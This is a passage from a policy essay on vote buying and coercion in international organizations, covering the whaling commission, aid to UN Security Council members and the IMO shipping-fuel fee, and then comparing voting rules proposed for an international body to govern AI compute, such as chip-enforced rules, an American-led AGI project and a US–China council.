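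*Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (Miller and Dolšak, 2007) and *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization* (Strand and Tuman, 2012) both found a link between Japanese aid and countries' support for Japan in the IWC. Whaling is a better test than most subjects because it divides allies. The United States and Australia are Japan's close partners but voted against it, so a country that sided with Japan was not just following its usual allies.

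A link between aid and votes still doesn't prove that the aid bought the votes. Japan gives fisheries aid to countries that depend on fishing, and their governments may share Japan's view that people should be free to hunt any species that is plentiful enough. The statements by Komatsu and Martin make payment a more likely explanation in some cases, but we can't tell from them how many votes would have gone the other way without the aid.

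### Aid and votes at the United Nations

The ten elected members of the UN Security Council serve for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006), the best-known study of these seats, compared each developing country's aid during its term with its aid in other years between 1946 and 2001. American aid rose by 59 percent when a country joined the Council, and UN aid rose by 8 percent.

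For the typical developing country, this came to about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In years when the Council dealt with major events, which Kuziemko and Werker identified by counting New York Times articles, the amounts were about $45 million and $8 million.

Comparing a country's aid in its years on the Council with its aid in other years removes much of the problem of shared interests. A long friendship with Washington might explain why a government always receives generous aid, but not why its aid rises when it takes its seat. If the government had become friendlier just before its election, its aid should have stayed high afterwards, but Kuziemko and Werker found that the extra money disappeared when the term ended.

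Later studies found the same pattern at the World Bank and the IMF, where the United States is the largest shareholder. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland reported in *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) that Council members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. Their *Global Horse Trading* (2009) found that members were also more likely to get IMF programmes, and *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) found that the IMF attached about 30 percent fewer conditions to members' loans.

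These results make it fairly certain that a seat on the Council attracts money. They are weaker evidence that the money changes votes. The Council adopts most resolutions unanimously or nearly so, and a donor might be paying for access, goodwill or help with the wording of a text.

Studies of the General Assembly measure votes directly, but it is harder to tell whether aid bought a vote or went to a government that was already friendly. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele examined 143 countries between 1973 and 2002 and concluded that American aid had bought support, mainly through grants and general budget support, which goes straight into a government's treasury. They did not find a comparable pattern for the other large Western donors.

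The difference between kinds of aid fits payment for votes, since a government can spend budget support as it likes. But Washington may prefer to give that kind of aid to governments it trusts, which would probably vote with it more often anyway. There is also a measurement problem, explained in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017). How often two countries vote alike depends partly on what comes up for a vote that year, so their agreement can rise without either changing its views. The finding that aid follows a Security Council seat is therefore more secure than the finding that aid buys votes in the Assembly.

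### The majority for a shipping fee

Threats can cost less than aid, because a government that gets its way does not have to carry them out. The clearest recent case is at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. It has 176 members with one vote each, according to *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis. In 2023 the members agreed to cut the industry's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by about 2050.

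The plan for getting there, the Net-Zero Framework, sets two standards for ships' fuel that tighten every year. A ship that misses the stricter standard would pay a fee into an IMO fund, and one that misses both would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with their costs. Zaritsky and Patrick estimate that the framework would cost the United States about $15 per person a year by 2030. They think the American government objects less to the amount than to a tax it would neither collect nor spend.

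American diplomats walked out of the talks in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the framework. Saudi Arabia then called a vote, which required only a simple majority, and the framework won 63 to 16 (UCL, 2025).

That vote approved the text but did not adopt it. The framework amends Annex VI of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, and only the annex's 108 parties can vote on adoption. The Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping's *Countdown how the IMO process works for the NZF* explains that adoption needs a two-thirds majority. Supporters seemed to have enough votes, because 89 percent of the parties that voted in April had voted yes, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*.

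### The threats of October 2025

The United States made some of its threats in public. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues set out the administration's opposition to the IMO's net-zero shipping deal in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* and warned that the administration would not hesitate to retaliate. On 10 October, a week before the expected vote, three cabinet members listed possible penalties, including sanctions, higher port fees and a ban on ships entering American ports. The Dutch government confirmed that American officials had warned it directly, according to Ships & Ports' *U.S. Threatens Tariffs to Torpedo IMO's Net-Zero Shipping Deal*.

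The private threats seem to have been more personal. For the New York Times report *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, Friedman, Bearak and Smialek interviewed nine American, European and developing-country diplomats involved in the talks. The diplomats said American officials had warned an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be able to go ashore in American ports, and had told Caribbean diplomats that they might be barred from the United States. American officials used their strongest language with small or dependent countries. In E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, eight European envoys, officials and observers gave a similar account, including threats to the visas of delegates' relatives.

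All these witnesses were anonymous. The US government denied making personal threats but did not deny the campaign, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said he had personally spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

On 17 October, before delegates could vote on adoption, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). It needed 54 votes. If four of its supporters had voted against it, the vote would have been tied and the meeting would have continued.

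The motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority, a lower threshold than adopting the framework required. Of the 127 states that voted on the motion or abstained, at least 19 could not have voted on the framework itself, because Annex VI has only 108 parties. The motion also gave governments a milder way to satisfy Washington, because they could describe their vote as a call for more time. Brazil said that a delay amounted to rejection. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* points out that the adjournment also held up unrelated measures, including a zone to reduce air pollution from ships in the North Atlantic.

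It is harder to say how many votes the threats changed. China and India had supported the framework in April and voted for the delay in October, and neither is easy to frighten with visa restrictions. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea moved from support to abstention, but shipowners in Greece and Cyprus had their own worries about the cost. UCL's researchers, quoted in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, called American and Saudi pressure central but found the whole shift difficult to explain. A State Department official told the New York Times that working with Saudi Arabia had helped countries with existing reservations to vote against the plan. That may well be true of some of them, but the result was so narrow that the threats needed to sway only a handful of governments to decide it.

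Some of the smallest states were also hard to sway. Several Pacific island countries that had abstained in April supported the framework in October, even though they thought it too weak. Rising seas threaten them more than American penalties do, so payments that might have bought their votes on whaling would not have been enough to change their position on the framework.

In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted in the General Assembly against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital, but the Assembly still passed a resolution against it by 128 to 9, with 35 abstentions. The threat was hard to believe because it covered most of the world at once, and many governments cared about Jerusalem. In the shipping case, the United States threatened particular countries with particular penalties, and most of their governments cared much less about ships'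 fuel.

### The shipping talks in 2026

In February of the next year, American officials were drafting a cable to warn dozens of countries against the fee, Schonhardt reported in *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (2026). In March the United States formally asked the IMO to drop the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026).

The majority nevertheless recovered at the committee's spring meeting, where 59 countries spoke for keeping the framework as the basis for talks and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Five states had returned to supporting the framework, and ten had moved from abstention to support. Only 24 countries backed Argentina's rival proposal, and only seven backed Japan's. But the framework's supporters made up just 54 percent of the 110 countries, and if those positions had been votes on adoption, it would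 have needed 74. Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026) reports that the delegates decided not to force a vote.

The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reported that by September observers thought at least two-thirds of the states supported a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money. But supporting a general approach is easier than voting for a particular text. The committee met again on 30 November, and within a day delegates no longer expected a vote on adoption that week, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026).

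The meeting instead approved an outline for further talks that weakens the framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline replaces the two fuel standards with one that would split into two at an unspecified date. It also lets companies meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping, perhaps at a profit, instead of paying into the fund, a proposal from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Ships would not have to comply before 2030, and even this version is not assured of a majority. Tuvalu's foreign minister said that island states were willing to continue the fight in other bodies, such as the International Court of Justice.

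The United States was still making threats that week. Shah reports in *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* that Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, told the Financial Times she had warned the countries with the largest ship registers of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan. By then the United States had held up the framework for more than a year without leaving the IMO, and no one has shown that it bought any votes with aid. Ships still pay for some of their emissions, because the European Union has priced emissions from ships calling at its ports since 2024.

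### Safeguards against each method

An organization can make recruitment harder by setting conditions for entry. The Whaling Commission has never required new members to have an interest in whaling, but in 2011 it required them to pay their dues by bank transfer from a government account. A year earlier, the Sunday Times had reported that officials from several countries were willing to discuss selling their votes to reporters posing as agents of a rich opponent of whaling. The new rule stops a lobbyist from paying a country's dues directly, but a donor can still send aid to the government, which then pays the dues itself. The IMO's rule on adoption is stricter because only states that have accepted a treaty can vote to adopt changes to it. The rule would have protected the framework better if it had also applied to the motion to adjourn.

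The usual remedy for vote buying is a secret ballot, because a buyer who cannot see the vote cannot be sure of getting what it paid for. The General Assembly elects the Security Council's non-permanent members this way, and governments do break their promises. Australia lost in 1996 after receiving fewer votes than pledges. But secrecy also prevents citizens from seeing how their government voted, and Martin could hardly have resigned over Dominica's vote if it had been secret.

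In the Whaling Commission, Japan, the country most often accused of buying votes, wanted secret ballots. It argued that small states feared reprisals from opponents of whaling, such as tourist boycotts. Members rejected its proposal in 2006 by 33 to 30. The argument was self-interested but had some merit, since a secret ballot protects voters from punishment as well as from buyers. A secret ballot might have helped the framework in London, although delegates would still have had to hide their views during a week of debate.

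International law gives threatened states little protection. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that no state may use economic measures to coerce another in the exercise of its sovereign rights. But in 1986, when Nicaragua complained of an American trade embargo and cuts in aid, the International Court of Justice did not consider them a breach of the customary rule against intervention. A 2023 law allows the European Union to answer economic coercion with trade measures of its own, which may help members such as the Netherlands. Jamaica has no comparable bloc to retaliate on its behalf.

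Higher thresholds make it harder for a state to buy a new decision, and they are the main reason Japan's 2006 majority achieved so little. They also make a decision easier to block. With 106 votes cast, a simple majority rule takes 54 votes to pass a proposal and 53 to stop it, while a two-thirds rule takes 71 to pass it and only 36 to stop it. If the IMO had also required two-thirds for adjournment, Saudi Arabia's motion would have fallen 14 votes short. The framework would then have gone to a vote, and if only the 49 states that voted against adjournment had supported it, 25 votes against it would have been enough to defeat it.

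## Voting rules proposed for an international AI compute body, 2025–2026

High voting thresholds made the Whaling Commission's decisions harder to buy but easier to block. Anyone designing an international body to control AI compute faces the same trade-off, and no such body exists to learn from. The proposals would require the body's consent for the largest uses of AI chips.

Such a body might permit a company to train a large new model, change the rules for chips (for example, by lowering the amount of computing that needs a permit), or shut down a data centre whose owner had broken those rules. It might also decide whether to release a model, either to paying customers or by publishing its weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. Unlike a decision to grant a permit, a decision to publish weights cannot be reversed by a later vote, because anyone can copy and run them.

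The same threshold can have opposite effects on these decisions. Suppose that 193 states have equal votes, and that approving a training run or closing a data centre takes two-thirds of all members, or 129 votes. By withholding their votes, 65 states could stop a company from starting its training run, but they could also keep a dangerous data centre open. In UNESCO and the OPCW, a failed proposal usually left things as they were. With chips, the effect of a failed vote would depend on the design, because engineers could build them to run until governments vote to stop them, or to stop unless governments vote to keep them running.

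### The United Nations votes on AI

The only AI bodies that governments have so far approved at the UN are ones that study or discuss the technology. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, along with a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern it. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On the same day the United States asked for a vote on a resolution about the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. It could have forced a vote on the AI panel too, but did not.

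The United States did ask for a vote six months later, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The list passed on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Since only yes and no votes counted, 60 yes votes would have been enough. But 72 states took no part, so the list would have fallen 12 votes short if the Assembly had required two-thirds of all its members. Under that rule, a compute body could fail to pass a proposal that almost no member opposed, because too many members were absent.

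The American delegation called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. It wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of the experts had lacked transparency.

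Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, expressed regret that there had to be a vote and said the group had consistently asked for international rules that gave developing countries a fair part in shaping AI's future. In August, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the same group, had asked for help building poorer countries' capacity and warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility in the negotiations for a compromise on its priorities. Developing countries had made similar requests in UNESCO in the 1970s.

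The American complaint about selection had some substance. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's technology office. But governments then voted on his 40 names as a single list. Ukraine objected to the Russian expert, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions, but it could not vote against him without voting against the other 39.

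The charge of overreach is weaker, because the panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report but has no power over compute. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from the month before the Assembly acted, confined both new bodies to non-military AI. American officials may have been thinking of powers a majority could add later, as the OPCW's members did in 2018. But the OPCW's majority acted under a treaty that already bound its members. The Assembly can only make recommendations on a subject like this, so it could not give the panel authority over anyone's chips.

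### China's cooperation organization

China has founded its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Twelve were Asian and ten African, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). More countries signed later, including Iran, Vietnam and Togo on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and was still preparing for full operation. China had just become the first member to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

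*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives WAICO's aim as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. According to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman emphasized technological cooperation, especially with developing countries. Neither amounts to control over members' chips. The United States is not among the reported signatories, so WAICO's members cannot outvote it there under any voting rule.

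Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI cannot be left to a handful of countries or companies, and that every nation needs to take part in decisions about it. But the most detailed plans for governing compute tend to give a few governments the decisive votes.

### Chips that obey only signed rules

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the voting rule into AI chips. Each chip would carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that checks what the chip's owner wants to run and blocks whatever the current rules forbid. It might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed certain safety checks.

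The rules would be software, and governments would change them by issuing an update. Each participating government would sign the updates it accepted with its own secret cryptographic key. The manufacturer would install the matching public keys on each chip so that the chip could check that signatures were genuine. The chip would install an update only if enough governments had signed it. An outvoted power could not ignore the result the way the Soviet Union ignored Trygve Lie's extended term, because its own chips would apply the new rules.

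In the basic design, a small set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, must all sign new rules, so each has a veto. Aarne and Petrie think this would keep one group from using the rules for its own political ends. However, it also lets the approver least worried about a danger decide how strictly the rules treat it. Adding approvers makes this worse, because a larger set is more likely to include a government that sees no danger, and it also slows agreement. Smaller states could share one approver's place as a bloc, but they would need a voting rule among themselves, so one-state-one-vote might still apply within the bloc.

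A new rule has no effect on a chip whose owner never installs it. The updates would therefore expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip with expired rules would lock until its owner installed new ones. But with expiry, an approver with a veto over new rules could stop AI chips all over the world by refusing to sign anything. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers extend the existing rules.

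Suppose there are five approvers and the current rules expire on 31 March. Four want a lower limit on training, but the fifth refuses, so the new limit fails. Any three of the five can then extend the old rules for another three months. If three refuse to sign the extension, the chips lock on 1 April.

The number of approvals needed for an extension also affects how governments might cheat. If there are only three approvers, two of them can threaten to let the chips lock unless the third makes concessions. Carrying out the threat would also hurt their own industries, unless they had secretly found a way around the locks. If one signature were enough for an extension, an approver could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips report which version they are running, and keeping the governments' keys in devices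 that won't sign two conflicting versions.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a fallback in which a chip with expired rules could revert to a permanent, stricter set instead of locking. The stricter rules would still allow small computations of any kind and the use of models already judged safe, so a deadlock would delay the development of the most advanced models without affecting most ordinary uses. They compare the fallback to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. They also doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

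Changing the general rules would require every approver's consent, but a single major state might be able to keep particular chips running. Each device might need an operating licence, and a signature from any one of several major states could be sufficient. A data centre would then lose the use of its chips only if all of those states refused to sign.

The veto has a serious weakness. A state that found a flaw in the security processors could use it to free its own chips, then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw, while everyone else still had to obey the rules. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even the possibility of this might make the system unacceptable to key states. They think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided that it dealt with the dangers. Under such an agreement, chips would only report how their owners used them, and governments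 would respond to violations by retaliating or leaving the agreement. No state could block a fix by withholding its signature, but the chips would not stop a state from breaking the rules either.

People would still have to make some decisions. A computer cannot always detect from a calculation whether somebody will misuse the result, so a signed rule could limit the size of a training run much more easily than it could forbid harmful purposes.

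### Voting by *k* of *n*

The main alternative that Aarne and Petrie discuss is an ordinary vote, in which an update needs signatures from *k* of the *n* members. The blocking minority is then

*n* − *k* + 1.

If an update needs the approval of *k* out of *n* members, *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it by refusing, since that leaves only *k* − 1 to approve it. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as *n* − *k*, which is one too low, because if exactly *n* − *k* members refuse, the other *k* can still pass the update.

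With 193 equal votes and a threshold of two-thirds of all members, a rule needs *k* = 129 votes to pass, and the blocking minority is 193 − 129 + 1, or 65. A great power would need 64 other states to join it in blocking a rule. Under a simple majority, *k* and the blocking minority would both be 97. If every member had to sign, *k* would be 193 and any one state could block, which would extend the approver system to the whole world.

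States need not have equal votes, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that even some large companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. They expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block new rules by itself, for fear that the others might combine against it.

Under a two-thirds rule, a state needs more than a third of all votes to have a veto. If the other 192 states kept one vote each, the United States would need 97. A decision would then take 193 of the 289 votes, one more than the other states had combined. For both the United States and China to have a veto, each would need 192 votes, more than the remaining 191 states combined.

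Three states cannot all have a veto under this rule, because each would need more than a third of the votes. To give all three a veto, the designers would have to raise the threshold or name certain states as approvers. At 85 percent, the threshold for some IMF decisions, up to six members could each hold enough votes to block a decision. Aarne and Petrie are therefore probably right to expect something like the approver system if several great powers take part, even if the system started out based on votes.

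Two proposals could make losing a vote less frightening. In one, the initial rules would limit what later rules may do, for example by forbidding any rule that singled out one state. But software would have to recognize such a rule, and a limit on a particular kind of chip might look neutral even though only one country used that chip. A "ratchet", under which rules can only become looser, would be easier to build. Owners would never have to accept a new restriction, but governments would have to start with very strict rules and could not tighten them in response to a danger they had overlooked.

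### A project with an American majority

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an organization that would build advanced AI as well as restrict it. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would hire one or more companies to develop it. Member countries would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) unless the project approved.

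The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four make equipment or parts that the chip industry depends on. China could join later and buy a share. MacAskill grants that a UN-led project would have more legitimacy and be more likely to include China, but he thinks it less feasible and more likely to get stuck in the Security Council.

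Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained forbidden models or attacked members, with half divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. Governments and companies outside the founding group could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

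Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with a 52 percent share, could pass them alone. No decision could pass without its support. MacAskill defends this as necessary to get the United States to join, since he thinks the most likely alternative is that it dominates AI anyway.

Major decisions need a double majority of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the principles that guide an AI's behaviour, deploying a model and releasing its weights. Six of the nine founders must agree, so any four can block a decision. Four of America's eight partners could do so however few shares they held, much as three investors can block a proposal in the Seabed Authority's Council.

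The United States would also need another 14⅔ percent of the votes. The other eight founders would together have 15 percent, just enough. If they held equal shares and one of them refused, the United States and the other seven would have 65.1 percent and would need more votes from outside the founding group. With only five partners, the minimum for the founders' count, the United States would need about 5.3 percent from other countries.

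Opponents would find it hard to block a major decision by vote share alone, because they would need more than a third of the votes, and the eight other founders and the countries in good standing would hold only 25 percent between them. America's partners would depend much more on the condition that six founders agree. That condition appears in the body of the note, but the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

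Companies could buy shares but could not vote, and MacAskill does not say whether their shares would count in the total used to calculate a majority. He also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so it is unclear whether a country in good standing that has not joined could vote with the shares it receives.

| Shares that count in the total | Total | American share of the votes |
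|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0 percent |
| All except 23 percent bought by companies | 77 | 67.5 percent |
| Only those of the nine founders | 67 | 77.6 percent |

In the second case the United States alone would hold two-thirds of the votes. It would also hold two-thirds at the start if the project counted only issued shares and had not yet sold any of the 23 percent. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so in either case the United States could rewrite the voting rules alone if the final text, like the draft treaty, left out the condition about founders. If companies' shares did count in the total, not voting them would have the same effect as voting no, and major decisions would be harder to pass.

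The list of major decisions does not include approving a country's request to train a model above 10²⁷ operations or changing that limit, so the United States, with its majority of the votes, could decide these important matters alone. A country that wanted to train its own large model would apparently need American consent and no one else's. However, the project's policy for developing AI safely needs two-thirds of the votes, which might limit what the American majority could do in ordinary decisions.

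MacAskill proposes physical and technical safeguards in addition to votes. Half the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" for the data centres, though he does not say whether one government could use a switch alone. If possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them.

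He wants these measures in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. Dividing the weights would probably protect its partners better than the switch would, because a US government that seized a data centre on its own territory might also be able to disconnect the switch.

### The precedent of Intelsat

MacAskill took much of his design from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the founders divided votes according to use of the network, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least one European country had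 to agree.

If members had not agreed within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some of those decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so European governments could delay a launch but not prevent it if those three sided with the United States. MacAskill proposes no such time limit, so a blocking minority in his project could block a decision indefinitely.

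Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, so the voting weights may have mattered mainly because everyone knew who would win a vote. The first agreement also required the United States to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent.

MacAskill's treaty would likewise be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat shows that the United States can give up a majority it has promised to renegotiate. But a government that controlled the only AGI might be far less willing to do so than one with a share in a satellite network.

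### A council of the United States and China

The last design is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that might last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers argue that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want a coalition of as many countries as possible, led by the United States and China.

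An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. At first the Council would have only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say this reflects where power over AI lies and lets the agreement adapt faster, because fewer governments have to approve a change. The Council could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. Countries outside the Council would have no vote in it. They would join the agreement for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions.

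In a council made up of only the United States and China, any rule requiring more than half the votes would require both, so each country would have a veto even without a veto clause. If a third state joined under majority rule, any two members could outvote the other. The United States and China would probably want an explicit veto before allowing a third state to join on those terms.

If the technical body needs the Council's approval to change a limit, either country can block the change. If its decisions stand unless the Council overrules them, either country can protect a decision that the other dislikes. The Seabed Authority handles mining applications in the second way, which makes a recommended plan very difficult to reject.

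The agreement itself would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft, so nobody would vote on whether to permit one. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring by coalition authorities, and smaller ones would need no permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using it and other existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

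A ban is safer than a permit system if the Council deadlocks, because large training runs stay illegal. But a fixed limit may weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that improved methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, the Council would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ operations to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, and to 10²² after a little more than four, to hold AI at the same level. If each reduction needed both votes, either country could block it. That is one reason the agreement would also restrict research into better methods.

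The chips would stay in the countries that have them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, leading AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first. They might catch a government cheating in secret, but they could not physically stop one that openly took over a data centre on its own territory. In that case, Scher and colleagues rely on sanctions and, if necessary, on other countries disrupting the project.

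### Permission, blocking and possession

The table shows the votes alongside the location of the chips, because a government that loses a vote may still have the data centres within its borders. For the two designs by Aarne and Petrie, it shows who can change the rules in the chips.

| Design | Who can permit | Who can block | Who holds the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie, with approvers | All approvers together | Any one approver | The chips' owners, with a processor in each chip that enforces the rules |
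| Aarne and Petrie, with 193 equal votes and a two-thirds threshold | Any 129 states | Any 65 states | The same |
| MacAskill, ordinary decisions | The United States alone | The United States alone | Half in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches |
| MacAskill, major decisions | Holders of two-thirds of the votes, including six of nine founders | The United States, any four founders, or holders of more than a third of the votes | The same |
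| Scher and colleagues, Council decisions | The United States and China together | Either of them | The countries where the chips are, in monitored facilities |

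## Would majority rule in a compute body restrain a dominant state or be captured?

Giving every state one vote in a compute body would take control away from the few governments that most of the detailed designs favour. That might restrain a dominant state, or let a coalition capture the body and use its powers against one country for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI.

Majority rule looks most useful for refusing new training runs and most dangerous for switching off data centres that are already running. But no compute body has ever operated, so claims about how governments would vote on chips, or whether a state would obey a shutdown order, are untested. Other organizations provide evidence for only some of the premises behind them, such as how governments recruit votes and how many states fail to turn up.

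### The case for protection

A leading state now largely decides for itself what its companies may train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines rules based on the amount of computing used, including the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked 2023 US executive order. It finds no independent technical means to check that developers report their training runs accurately. In a body of 193 members with equal votes, a state that wanted a very large training run would first have to persuade 96 others, or 128 if approval required two-thirds of all members.

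A majority could also act when the leading state is the danger, for example if its government has taken over a powerful AI system and means to use it against its neighbours. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares shared control over the start of a training run to "distributing a veto". Such a veto would let other governments stop the leader's next run. But if the leader also had a veto over enforcement, it could protect itself, as Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on vetoes, but acknowledge that a supermajority's power over a single state could be a desirable check on concentrated power.

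In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a simple model that supports sharing control. They suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn an AI project into an autocracy. If *n* governments would have to conspire to do it, the chance that all their leaders want to is 0.2 to the power *n*, or 0.16 percent for four governments. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, which they may not be, since authoritarian movements spread across borders and one government can bribe or frighten another. Still, a plot that needs several governments is harder to organize than one that needs only one.

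States might accept majority rule if they do not know who will be ahead when it matters. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state could agree to a supermajority's power over individual states if it were unsure whether it would be the one outvoted. Suppose a state thinks it has a probability *p* of becoming the leader. If it leads, the majority's restraint costs it *L*, and if another state leads, restraining that state is worth *G* to it. It should accept the rule if

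(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

A state with a one in five chance of leading should accept limits on the leader even if, as leader, it would lose almost four times as much from them as it would gain if another state led. At four in five, it should accept them only if the loss would be less than a quarter of the gain. The argument is therefore strong for most of the world and weak for the United States, whose participation matters most.

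A leader might still accept out of fear. In a model by Aarne and Petrie, keeping to an agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the state's chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first, the state keeps to the agreement when

*W*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

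With *W* = 1.5, the upper value in their example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would prefer the agreement only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 percent. This calculation values the agreement at 1, which assumes that it is equal and preserves the balance of power. If the leader feared that a hostile majority would misuse the body, and so valued the agreement at only 0.9, the risk would have to exceed 25 percent. Safeguards against capture of the body by a majority may therefore be necessary to persuade the leader to join. The numbers are illustrative, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive than the model implies.

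### The case for capture

A coalition that controlled the rules could slow down one country's chips without naming the country. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that throttles a type of chip or AI model used mainly in one state. They think the motive might be a political quarrel or a wish to make the leading developer share its technology.

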